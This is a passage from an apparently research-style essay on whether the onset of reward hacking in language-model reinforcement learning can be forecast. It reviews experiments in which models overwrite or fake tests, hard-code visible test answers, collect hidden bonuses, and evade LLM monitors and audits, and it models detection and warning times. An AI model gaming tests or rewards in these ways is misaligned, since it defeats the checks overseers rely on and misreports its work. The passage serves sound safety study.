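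Assuming growth by a constant factor predicts an exploit's spread better once the exploit is common. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports when particular words appeared in 20%, 40% and 60% of high-scoring answers to medical questions, with three sizes of bonus for using them. With a bonus of 0.5, the words reached 20% at step 93 and 40% at step 103, from which a constant rate correctly predicts 60% at step 111. With a bonus of 1.0, the predicted and actual steps were both 100. With the smallest bonus, 0.3, growth slowed, and the words reached 60% at step 168 rather than the predicted 161.

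In the same study, a strict output format that earned a bonus on instruction-following tasks took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. In log-odds, this growth was about 25 times slower than that of the favoured words on the medical questions. The size of the bonus made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the model, Qwen3-4B, found the format hard to produce. When asked for the format, it produced it in 66% of 300 attempts, but it produced the favoured words every time. The second premise therefore fails for some exploits even after the policy has found them and uses them often.

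### Competition from the intended task

In another set of experiments, Prime Intellect added a hidden reward for using the word "silver" to writing tasks with explicit requirements. One prompt asked for a short piece on the benefits of exercise and listed nine checks, including exactly five sentences, no commas and no capital letters. The total reward was a weighted average of the task score and the hidden score. Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same and changed only how the checks produced the task score.

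| How the task was scored | Task score during training | Steps until half the responses used "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

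The word spread fastest when the model had no way to improve its task score, because the task was too hard or the score was already perfect. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between gradients, the directions in which the two parts of the reward push the model's weights.

The advantage formula suggests why. If all eight responses get the same task score, only the hidden word makes their rewards differ. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the only response containing "silver" an advantage of 2.5, however small the word's weight in the total reward. Suppose instead, for illustration, that the word adds 0.1 to the reward and that the task's contribution varies within the group with a standard deviation of 0.2. The advantage of an otherwise average response with the word drops to about 0.4, and differences in task score also affect which responses are reinforced.

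Prime Intellect gives one figure for each scoring rule. Onset varied enough between seeds in Deng and colleagues' coding runs that the gaps between 47, 51 and 58 steps could be luck, but the gap between 38 and 77 is probably too large to be. Repeating the experiment would be cheap and quick, since a run costs about $0.64 and takes half an hour.

Easy tasks encouraged hacking here but discouraged it in Wong and colleagues' coding runs and Lyu and colleagues' mathematics runs, probably because the exploits relate to the task differently. "Silver" earns extra reward on top of a perfect score. In the coding runs, overwriting the tests replaced solving the problem and earned no more than an honest solution, so a model that could already solve the problem had little to gain from it. If an exploit of that kind always earns full reward, its advantage in a large group falls from 2.0 when 20% of responses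 succeed to 0.33 when 90% do.

Changes intended to prevent the hack sometimes made it faster. When Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains, the word spread further, apparently because the ban also made the task score harder to raise. Prime Intellect also tried system messages, which are instructions placed before the user's prompt. A message telling the model not to write about metals brought the takeoff forward from step 64 to step 41 in the 1B model and from step 66 to step 53 in the 3B model. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely despite the instruction. A message permitting the model to optimise for any scoring pattern brought the takeoff forward to step 51 in the 1B model, but the 3B model with that message didn't hack within 100 steps. Each result again comes from a single run, and the conflicting results for permission show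 that such runs are weak evidence.

In the runs where "silver" took over, it went from near zero to about half of responses in about 20 steps. If "near zero" means 1%, this corresponds to r = 0.23, the same rate as for the common words in the forest stories. The within-group variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the takeoff, when between 34% and 58% of responses contained the word. This is expected because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1/2.

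### Is any exploit too rare to spread?

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" for hacks. In its view, any exploit with a nonzero probability will eventually be amplified, though rarer ones take longer. The experiment supports this for exploits that appear in as few as about one in 640 responses. At that rate, the run easily finds them within a few steps.

Conditions in the forest experiment were also favourable. It used a single prompt with no other requirements, so every reward for a word directly affected all later responses, and little competed with it. Its learning rate of 10⁻⁴ was a hundred times the rate Lyu and colleagues used. In Lyu and colleagues' unplanted run, no exploit took over within 300 steps. The two experiments also used different models, tasks and judges, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that an exploit can take longer than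 a whole run to take over.

A much rarer exploit will eventually take over in an endless run if the policy's propensity to use it stays where the last reward left it, but it may not if other training lowers that propensity between rewards. Real runs are finite, so whether a one-in-a-million exploit matters in practice depends on how far each reward moves the policy.

### How many rewards takeoff needs

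Let k again be the number of rewards an exploit must collect, at close to its original rate, before it starts to spread noticeably. The larger k is, the easier it is to predict when this will happen. The relative spread of the waiting time is 1/√k, which is 32% for k = 10 and 6% for k = 300. If the average wait is 100 steps in each case, nine runs out of ten will take between 5 and 300 steps when k = 1, between 54 and 157 when k = 10, and between 91 and 110 when k = 300.

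Experiments give only a rough idea of k. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer that was not in the final-answer box. The policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples, a count within the range they found in their main runs. Such counts overstate k because they include rewards given when the exploit was already becoming more common.

A fixed k is also a simplification, since the first reward already makes the second one likelier. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each reward multiplies the propensity by m and that nothing changes it between rewards. If the first reward takes 1/λ steps on average, the second takes 1/(λm), the third 1/(λm²), and so on. For an exploit rare enough that λ is far below one, the average time to takeoff is close to

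(1/λ) · m/(m − 1),

and the relative spread is √((m − 1)/(m + 1)). Setting this equal to 1/√k gives k = (m + 1)/(m − 1), the number of equally spaced rewards that would produce the same spread.

| Effect of each reward on the propensity | Average time to takeoff, compared with the wait for the first reward | Relative spread | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 1.1 times | 90% | 1.2 |
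| Three times as high | 1.5 times | 71% | 2 |
| 25% higher | 5 times | 33% | 9 |
| 5% higher | 21 times | 16% | 41 |
| 1% higher | 101 times | 7% | 201 |

The one-in-a-million exploit earns its first reward after an average of 3,900 steps. If each reward triples the propensity, takeoff comes after about 5,900 steps on average, and the timing varies widely between runs. If each reward raises the propensity by 5%, roughly the figure that fitted the planted words, takeoff comes after about 82,000 steps. Weaker reinforcement makes the timing vary less between runs, but it also means that most runs are too short for very rare exploits to take off.

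The argument against forecasting faces a difficulty because an unpredictable onset requires both a rare exploit and a policy that changes a great deal after one or two rewards. If the exploit is rare but the policy responds weakly, reward hacking never begins in most runs.

### Discovery-limited and growth-limited runs

Onset is discovery-limited when most of the time before it is spent waiting for the first reward or the first few, and growth-limited when most of it is spent on the spread that follows. In a discovery-limited run, k is close to one and the date of onset depends largely on luck. In a growth-limited run, k is large and the date depends mainly on the starting propensity and the growth rate, both of which developers can try to measure.

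An exploit that appears in every batch is growth-limited, meaning that most of the time to takeoff comes after the first reward, unless it takes over almost at once. For a rarer exploit, the regime depends on m, the factor by which each reward multiplies the policy's propensity to use the exploit. The wait for the first reward makes up two-thirds of the time to takeoff if each reward triples the propensity, but only about 5% if each reward raises it by 5%.

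By this standard, the experiments described so far are mostly growth-limited. In Wong and colleagues' coding runs and Lyu and colleagues' mathematics runs, most of the delay probably came after the first reward, as it did for "Tuesday". The coding run in which hacking took over despite a faulty monitor is the closest to being discovery-limited, though the other two runs with that monitor suggest that a first reward was not enough by itself for hacking to take over.

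This evidence is skewed, however. Researchers who want to study reward hacking choose environments where it appears within a few hundred steps, and they often plant the exploit to make sure it does. If the policy found an exploit in only one run in twenty, the environment would usually appear to have no hacking. So the lack of clear discovery-limited examples in small experiments doesn't mean such cases are rare in long commercial training runs.

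### What makes each reward count for more

A higher learning rate lowers k. In Fabbricatore and Palyulin's equation, average growth is proportional to the learning rate, while the variance of the random term is proportional mainly to the square of the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate therefore halves the time an exploit needs to spread but makes the outcome noisier, as if k had been cut in half. Deng and colleagues also found that changing only the learning rate could shift onset considerably. The learning rate might explain part of the gap between the planted words, whose growth suggests a k of about 40, and Lyu and colleagues' exploits, which were rewarded hundreds of times at a much lower learning rate.

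The spread of an exploit also depends on how far learning on one prompt carries over to others. If a reward affects only the prompt on which the policy earned it, the policy has to discover the exploit separately for nearly every problem. In an environment with 992 problems and 16 problems per step, that prompt comes back after 62 steps on average. If learning carries over fully, the policy is already more likely to use the exploit on every prompt in the next batch, and a single reward can affect hundreds of times as many later attempts.

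Deng and colleagues estimated this effect for individual prompts. For each one, they fitted a number that measures how much reinforcing a hack on that prompt raises hacking on the others. Their environment showed the model some of the tests, so it could write code that gave the right answers only for those examples. The prompt with the strongest effect asked for the number of ways to colour a grid. The model's code returned the correct number for three particular grid sizes and zero for every other size.

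In that environment, most programs that passed only the visible tests were ordinary failed attempts. Blatant hard-coding of the answers was much rarer at the start, but it eventually dominated. This is plausibly because each failed attempt is wrong in its own way, while hard-coding is a single strategy that works on almost any problem with visible tests, so reinforcing it on one problem makes it more likely on the others. An exploit's initial frequency can thus be a poor guide to how fast it will spread, even when every reward is the same size.

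In Prime Intellect's experiments, the 3B model took off two steps later than the 1B model without a system message, and twelve steps later with the warning about metals. Prime Intellect attributes the delay to the larger model's greater capacity to improve at the intended task, which would mean stronger competition for the hidden word. These small-scale results don't support the expectation that larger models generalise from fewer rewards, which would lower k and move more exploits into the discovery-limited regime.

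## Why reward curves give little warning

The third premise of the argument against forecasting is that nothing in the reward curves changes before hacking begins. The curves plot the average proxy reward, in which an exploit counts as much as an honest success. A rising curve can therefore mean that the model is learning the task, learning to cheat, or both, whether the exploit spreads in ten steps or several hundred.

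### How closely a flawed proxy can track the true reward

Suppose every response scores 0 or 1, and the proxy and the true reward agree except on exploits, which score 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The model honestly solves the task in half of its responses throughout training. A share p of its responses are exploits, which replace failures, so the remaining 1/2 − p are honest failures.

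The average proxy reward is 1/2 + p and the average true reward is 1/2. Both rewards equal 1 only when the model honestly succeeds, so their covariance is 1/2 − (1/2)(1/2 + p), or (1 − 2p)/4. The standard deviations are √(1 − 4p²)/2 for the proxy and 1/2 for the true reward. Dividing the covariance by their product gives the correlation:

√((1 − 2p)/(1 + 2p)).

| Hack rate | Average proxy reward | Correlation with the true reward |
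|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.501 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.33 |

A developer who tested this proxy before training, when one response in a thousand was an exploit, would measure a correlation of about 0.998 and might reasonably call the proxy excellent. The correlation would still be 0.82 when one response in ten was an exploit, and by then exploits would account for a sixth of all the reward. The developer couldn't see the correlation fall during training, because calculating it requires the true reward.

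The average proxy reward rises when hacking begins, but at first the rise is too small to see. With 256 responses per step, the average has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points, and a hack rate of 1% raises the average by only one point. Averaging over ten steps reduces the error to about one point, which makes smaller changes visible but doesn't show what caused them. An increase from 50% to 60% could come from hacking or from the improvement a developer hopes to see.

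If exploits replace correct solutions instead of failures, the correlation follows the same formula, but the average proxy reward doesn't change. The model's true success rate could fall from 50% to 10% while the reward curve stayed flat.

### How much notice an audit gives

Reading the responses can give more warning than watching the reward curve. By the same arithmetic as for the waiting time, an auditor who reads n random responses has a chance of about e^(−np) of seeing no example of an exploit with propensity p. An audit of 1,000 responses would miss an exploit about 90% of the time if its propensity were one in 10,000 and about 37% of the time if it were one in 1,000, but almost never if it were one in 100. An audit therefore usually finds nothing when p is well below 1/n, and the proxy and the true reward then agree perfectly in the sample.

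Once the exploit is common enough to find, the warning time left depends on how fast it spreads. The table below uses the earlier formula for logistic growth, in which the log-odds of the exploit rise by r per step.

| Hack rate when the monitor notices | Steps to 50% at r = 0.05 | At r = 0.2 | At r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 138 | 35 | 9 |
| 1% | 92 | 23 | 6 |
| 10% | 44 | 11 | 3 |

The growth rate in the middle column is close to that of Prime Intellect's more common planted words. At that rate, a monitor that reads 20 responses per step would probably find its first exploit at a hack rate of about 0.6%, with 25 steps left. Reading 200 would leave 37. Because growth is exponential, reading ten times as many responses always adds the same amount of notice, ln(10)/r, which is about 12 steps here.

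By comparison, the average reward in the earlier example has risen by two standard errors when the hack rate reaches about 6%. That gives 14 steps of warning, but only to someone who already suspects that the increase comes from reward hacking.

Infrequent checks can leave no warning at all. Lyu and colleagues' rule requires a rise of five percentage points at two successive evaluations, ten steps apart. At r = 0.2, the hack rate goes from 5% to 50% in 15 steps, while the second evaluation comes between 10 and 20 steps after the rate passes 5%. In about half of such runs, the hack rate would already exceed 50% when the second evaluation confirmed that hacking had begun. The rule works for dating onset after the fact, but a developer who wanted to stop a run in time would need more frequent checks and probably a program that can pause training by itself.

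### Jumps between agents and jumps within a run

The idea that reward hacking can arrive abruptly predates recent work on language models. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and compared agents of different capability. They measured capability mainly by the number of parameters in the agent's neural network, which they varied by two to four orders of magnitude. In some environments they also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions, or the quality of its observations.

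Under five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases, three in traffic and one in the COVID-19 simulation, it fell sharply at a particular network size. Pan and colleagues call these sharp drops phase transitions. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but used the average speed of all cars as the proxy. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Large networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but prevented the passengers on the ramp from completing their commutes.

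Pan and colleagues plot these drops but do not state their sizes or give a numerical rule for when a drop counts as a phase transition. The count of four therefore depends partly on judgement.

All four transitions appear in comparisons of separately trained agents of different sizes, not within a single training run. The only comparison over training time comes from Riverraid, with a proxy that under-penalised jerky movement. The true reward rose with the proxy at first and then declined, and Pan and colleagues mark no transition. Their results are a good reason not to extrapolate from small models to large ones, but they provide no direct evidence about whether the first half of a run predicts the second.

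Another Riverraid experiment came closer to a chance discovery. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and some agents found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

They also measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 complete attempts at each task, once with an agent from the first 1% of training and once with the agent that earned the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower after training but still high, and it was negative in only one setting. So a proxy can stay strongly correlated with the true reward even while optimising the proxy does harm. A sample of 30 attempts also has about a three in four chance of missing an exploit that occurs in 1% of attempts.

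Since trends in reward seemed an unreliable guide, Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by their behaviour. They took a small or medium-sized agent that people had checked, measured how much another agent's choices of action differed from that agent's, and treated a large difference as a sign of hacking. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen bad agent above a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and each of the three detectors they tabulate scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. The detector that did best on the COVID-19 task scored 88% there but 57% on one of the traffic tasks. These scores are imprecise because there were only 10 to 23 agents per task. The detectors also classify finished agents, so even a perfect score would not show that they could forecast when hacking begins.

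Coding experiments provide better evidence of a quick change within a run. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models trained on LeetCode problems went through the same three phases. For about the first ten steps, they tried to rewrite the tests and failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly went back to solving the problems. Then they returned to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that always passed, and this strategy dominated the rest of training.

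In the 15 steps before hacking took over, the models were behaving better than before, and a developer watching their reward would have had little reason for concern. The failed attempts in the first ten steps were a warning only to someone who read the responses. The three phases appeared with all five random seeds for both models, so a developer who had already seen one run could have roughly predicted when hacking would begin in the next, even without a warning from the reward curve.

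### What the theory of tipping points predicts

Ecologists and climate scientists have studied for decades whether warning signs precede sudden changes. Ritchie and Sieber (2018), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, compare a system to a particle at the bottom of a well, moved about by random pushes. Gradually changing conditions can make the well shallower until it disappears, which is called bifurcation-induced tipping. Before that happens, the particle returns to the bottom more and more slowly after each push. It therefore wanders further (rising variance), and each position resembles the previous one more closely (rising autocorrelation). These are the two standard early-warning signs.

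The simplest model of such a particle is

dX = −αX dt + σ dB,

where α is the strength of the pull towards the bottom and σ dB is the random push. Its variance is σ²/(2α), and the correlation between positions a time s apart is e^(−αs). If α falls from 5 to 0.5, the variance increases tenfold and the correlation over 0.1 units of time rises from 0.61 to 0.95.

In noise-induced tipping, the well keeps its shape and an unusual series of pushes carries the particle over the rim. Ritchie and Sieber give the standard approximation for the rate of escape:

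κ ≈ (√(αβ)/2π) · e^(−ΔU/D).

Here α and β describe how sharply the well curves at the bottom and at the rim, ΔU is the height of the rim, and D is the strength of the noise. As long as these stay constant, so does the hazard, and neither the variance nor the autocorrelation has any trend.

Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, examined an apparent exception. In earlier simulations, they had selected records in which a chance jump occurred, and many of these showed rising variance and autocorrelation just before the jump. The ecologist J. M. Drake suggested using this pattern to forecast such jumps. Boettiger and Hastings then simulated a system with only one resting point, so it could not jump to another state, and selected the records in which the system had wandered unusually far from that point. These records showed the same pattern. The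 pattern meant that a large excursion was already under way, and such excursions are fast. The average wait for an excursion of size L grows as e^(L²/σ²), while the excursion's duration grows only as ln(L/σ). Increasing L/σ from 3 to 4 makes the wait about 1,100 times as long and the excursion only 26% longer.

Researchers who look back at runs where the model hacked its reward may well find some disturbance in the curves just before the hacking began, and they could easily mistake it for a warning. To know whether it is one, they would also have to count how often the same disturbance appears in runs without hacking.

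Chance jumps can come with a warning if the well is changing. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes wells that become narrower and steeper while escape becomes more likely, so variance and autocorrelation fall. *Precursors to Rare Events in Stochastic Resonance* (2019) proposes an indicator for systems pushed back and forth by a regular external rhythm. Neither gives a general method, because an observer must know the kind of system before choosing a signal. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* (2024) tested four signals on simulated networks, and none was reliable before shifts caused by noise.

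Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, explain that the standard warning signs can miss a coming transition or give a false alarm because slow recovery and a high risk of escape are different properties. In the simplest kind of well that disappears at a threshold, reducing the distance to the threshold to a quarter halves the recovery speed but lowers the rim to an eighth of its height. They also analyse a system in which variance rises a thousandfold and autocorrelation reaches 0.9997 even though the system comes no closer to tipping.

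Waiting for a very rare exploit resembles noise-induced tipping, since a constant propensity gives a constant hazard and no trend. Variance would be a particularly poor warning sign. In the example with 50% true success, the variance of the proxy reward is (1 − 4p²)/4, where p is the hack rate, so a hack rate of 1% lowers the variance by 0.04%. A model that improves from 20% to 50% without any hacking raises it by 56%, and the steady rise in its average reward also produces autocorrelation. Applying the standard warning signs to reward curves would therefore mostly give false alarms from successful training.

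The analogy with the particle stops holding once the model discovers the exploit. A force pulls the particle back as it climbs, so it crosses the rim only by chance, whereas training reinforces a rewarded exploit. If the exploit must be rewarded hundreds of times before it takes off, the hack rate rises over many steps, and anyone who counts exploits can see it rising. The theory also assumes that the observer records the quantity that will jump. In training that quantity is the hack rate, which a developer can estimate by reading responses, and other measurements of the model may change even earlier.

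### Gradual and sudden onset

If most hacking begins gradually, the second premise is doubtful. The third is less doubtful, because a slow rise in exploits raises the proxy reward just as slow improvement at the task does.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) reported the figures given earlier, 67% gradual onsets and 24% sudden ones, in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They revised the paper in January 2026 and renamed it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The first version has several weaknesses as evidence on this point.

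The experiments used arcade games, simulated robots and small navigation tasks. An episode was one complete attempt. Shihab and colleagues describe a gradual onset of hacking as taking more than 200 episodes and a sudden one as taking 10 to 20, but they don't explain how they classified onsets in between. Experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes. The researchers counted each remaining episode as hacking if at least three of their own six detectors flagged it, and they acknowledge that this procedure is circular.

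The number of episodes is also puzzling. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten seeds per combination should give 750 runs, which works out to about 20 episodes per run. That is too few to show a rise over 200 episodes, unless the analysed episodes were a sample from much longer runs.

Detector errors could also make a sudden onset look gradual. On the expert-labelled episodes, 78.4% of flagged episodes were real hacking, and the detectors caught 81.7% of the real cases. Since 21.3% of these episodes involved hacking, the detectors must have wrongly flagged about 6% of the clean ones, so a run that began hacking abruptly would seem to have hacked occasionally beforehand. The split between sudden and gradual onsets still suggests that onset isn't always sudden in this kind of training, but the percentages are too uncertain to apply to language models.

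A better source is CHERRL, the test environment behind the runs in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where a judge gave a bonus for an irrelevant feature. Because CHERRL records the bonus separately from the quality score, the researchers can see when the model starts to collect it. They date onset to the first step at which the bonus has opened a gap between the proxy and quality scores, and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most frequent step. The range from the earliest step to the latest shows how sudden the onset was.

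| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Polite or reassuring closing | 1.02 | 68 | 11 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 4 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 46 |
| Instruction following | Strict format | 0.86 | 301 | 142 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 6 |
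| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 14 |

Four of the six onsets were sharp, one was slower, and the strict format took hold over more than a hundred steps. The two self-praise runs come closest to the pattern the argument describes. They went more than 450 steps before onset, then rose through all 12 pairs of thresholds within 14 steps. In the typical run, the proxy reward kept climbing after onset while the quality score levelled off or fell, so the proxy curve alone would have looked like success.

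However, the first 60 steps contained some information about when reward hacking would begin, hundreds of steps later. The odds ratio from those steps, which measures how closely the feature accompanied good answers, has a rank correlation of −0.83 with the date of onset. A random ordering of six runs would show a negative correlation at least this strong only about 3% of the time. But calculating the odds ratio requires the quality score and the identity of the rewarded feature, and a developer watching the proxy reward would have neither.

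CHERRL also tests whether a monitor can recognise an exploit in the responses it is given. The researchers gave a language model three responses, with the reasoning behind them, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and asked it to look for hacking one step at a time. It flagged no hacking in any of the three medical runs, and showing it the proxy reward as well didn't help. The responses very probably included many exploits, because in five of the six runs the feature became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps of onset. But an invitation to "feel free" to ask more questions looks like ordinary politeness in any single answer.

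A more capable monitor, which could choose which steps to inspect and compare early answers with late ones, detected hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when hacking began fell within the range given by the different thresholds in four runs, and missed that range by five and six steps in the other two. But it had logs of the whole run, so it could use evidence from after onset. The warning times calculated above assume a monitor that recognises the exploit when it first appears, so they are too optimistic for subtle exploits.

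### Why damage from learned reward models is smoother

One kind of reward hacking does follow a smooth and predictable curve. Developers often train a reward model on human comparisons of responses and use its score as the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimises such a score too far. A separate "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human judgement, so the researchers could track the true reward throughout. The true reward rose and then fell, and a simple formula predicted its course.

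The formula uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from where it started. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward under reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The slope of this curve is β ln(d*/d), where d* = e^(α/β − 1) is the position of the peak. The slope therefore shrinks steadily on the way up, and the gain is back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. In principle, two accurate measurements of the gold reward early in training would be enough to find α and β and predict where the decline will begin.

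The pattern seems fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model, and that its error is half that of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the peak's position depends on the number of human comparisons used to build the proxy.

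A likely reason for the smoothness is that a learned reward model is slightly wrong about nearly every response. For example, it might score long answers a little too high, and every response has some length. The policy samples responses affected by this flaw from the first step, so each update can exploit it a little more without the policy having to discover it first.

Best-of-n sampling supports this explanation. This method draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without training the policy. In the 2022 experiments, it also led to over-optimisation, with a similar relation between proxy and gold scores. The overrated responses must therefore have been among the starting policy's ordinary output. However, a loophole with a propensity of one in a million would turn up in only 0.1% of sets of 1,000 responses.

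The KL divergence gives little warning of such a loophole either. If training raised an exploit's frequency from one in a million responses to 1% and changed nothing else, the divergence would increase by only about 0.08, which would be hard to notice because ordinary learning also changes the policy. At a hack rate of 50%, the increase would be about 6.2.

Even with a learned reward model, the proxy curve doesn't reveal when the true reward peaks, because the proxy score can keep rising while the true reward falls. But a developer who occasionally measures the true reward can fit a curve to those measurements and extrapolate. If there were a loophole the model hadn't yet found, the same measurements would show honest improvement, and they would be correct until the exploit began to spread.

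## Prior knowledge and deliberate search for exploits

The waiting-time model treats discovery as a matter of chance. One objection is that a model should produce an exploit far more often if it has read about the exploit or examines its environment for flaws. The first premise would then hold only for models that neither know about an exploit nor look for one.

### A few hacks in the fine-tuning data

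In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's earlier training matters. The model plays a number game in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. It edits two files, one containing the problem and the other the test, and can earn the reward dishonestly by changing either. A program can easily compute the true reward by checking whether the answer reaches the original target.

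With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the game. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Because they had kept every solution that passed the test, and o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, about 190 of the examples (1.2%) were hacks.

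That was enough for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Both began reinforcement learning with a hack rate near zero, started to hack within 100 steps, and peaked at 80% to 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of responses when it always chose the most likely next word and in 85.0% with random sampling. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from reinforcement learning alone, hacked in about 60% with either method. But the hack rate stayed below 20% for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and near zero for Llama-3.1-8B.

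When the researchers removed the hacks, fewer than 200 examples, from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout. Exploits had dominated the run that included those examples.

The waiting-time formula explains why so few examples could matter. Suppose the trainer drew eight responses to each of 32 problems per step, and the fine-tuned model reproduced the hacks as often as they appeared in its data. The first batch would contain three exploits on average, and at least one with 95% probability. The exploit's spread would then take up nearly all of the time before onset.

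Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking started latest with the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three sets, although the 5% set contained only 100 hacks. After training on the original data, which contained about 190 hacks, its rate had stayed below 20%. Either the share of hacks matters more than their number, or the much larger set of honest solutions in the original data had taught the model to play well enough that it gained little by cheating.

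The results for Qwen2.5-3B support the second explanation. With 5% hacks in its fine-tuning data, the model levelled off at a hack rate of about 19%, below the 60% it reached without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on examples that include exploits can therefore reduce hacking if the rest of the examples teach the task.

The data also influenced which exploit the models used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the test with a function that returned "True", one of the tricks o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not been fine-tuned on such examples, changed the target number instead. In one response it failed to reach 57, suggested that the problem might contain an error, and changed the target to 175, which it could reach. This looks more like confusion than a plan. On the same problem, the 7B model wrote that it could override the test to guarantee a pass.

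### Documents about hacks

MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic told their model about hacks before training it on the company's own coding environments. In some runs the prompt described the hacks, and in others the model had first trained on synthetic documents about them. The likely reason, which Yudelson and Ivanov mention in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, is that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get its Claude models to discover hacks otherwise. That difficulty is some evidence for the first premise. But an experiment that supplies the exploit can't show how long a model would have taken to find it.

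Knowing about an exploit does not always lead a model to use it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three ways to pass tests without solving the problem. The models learned the facts but were mostly no more likely to hack than before unless the prompt mildly encouraged it. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to hack with each of two random seeds, while neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack with either seed.

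Even the successful runs needed more responses per problem and a looser limit on how far one update can raise the probability of an unlikely response. By contrast, when the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to hack under most settings, even though the prompt also included an instruction not to.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B for 24 steps on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, with and without documents that described hacking as acceptable and helpful to developers. The prompt contained hints about the hacks in every run. Nearly every run with the documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, while runs without them began later and some never learned to hack. The documents thus made onset earlier and more regular, though each condition had only four or five runs. Honest solutions also had little chance of passing the wrong tests,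 so almost nothing competed with the exploit.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments without giving them any documents, and both models found their first hacks fairly easily. GPT-OSS 120b replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It was one of the two models that had failed to pick up hacks from documents in Golechha and colleagues' runs. Kimi K2.5 hacked in several environments but never found an exploit in one called SWE-Fixer. The environments and training settings differed between the two studies, so a model that doesn't discover exploits under one setup may well do so under another.

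### Finding exploits when asked and when not asked

EleutherAI's experiments separate the ability to find an exploit from the tendency to look for one. Its testbed has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, and the problem descriptions contain hints that make it possible to work out each exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly in this testbed unless the prompt asked them to hack. In an example run with a Qwen 3 model, the gap between scores on the flawed and secure tests grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the flawed tests had missed.

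EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in less than 5%.

A rough way to express this is to split the propensity into two parts:

p = p₀ + sf.

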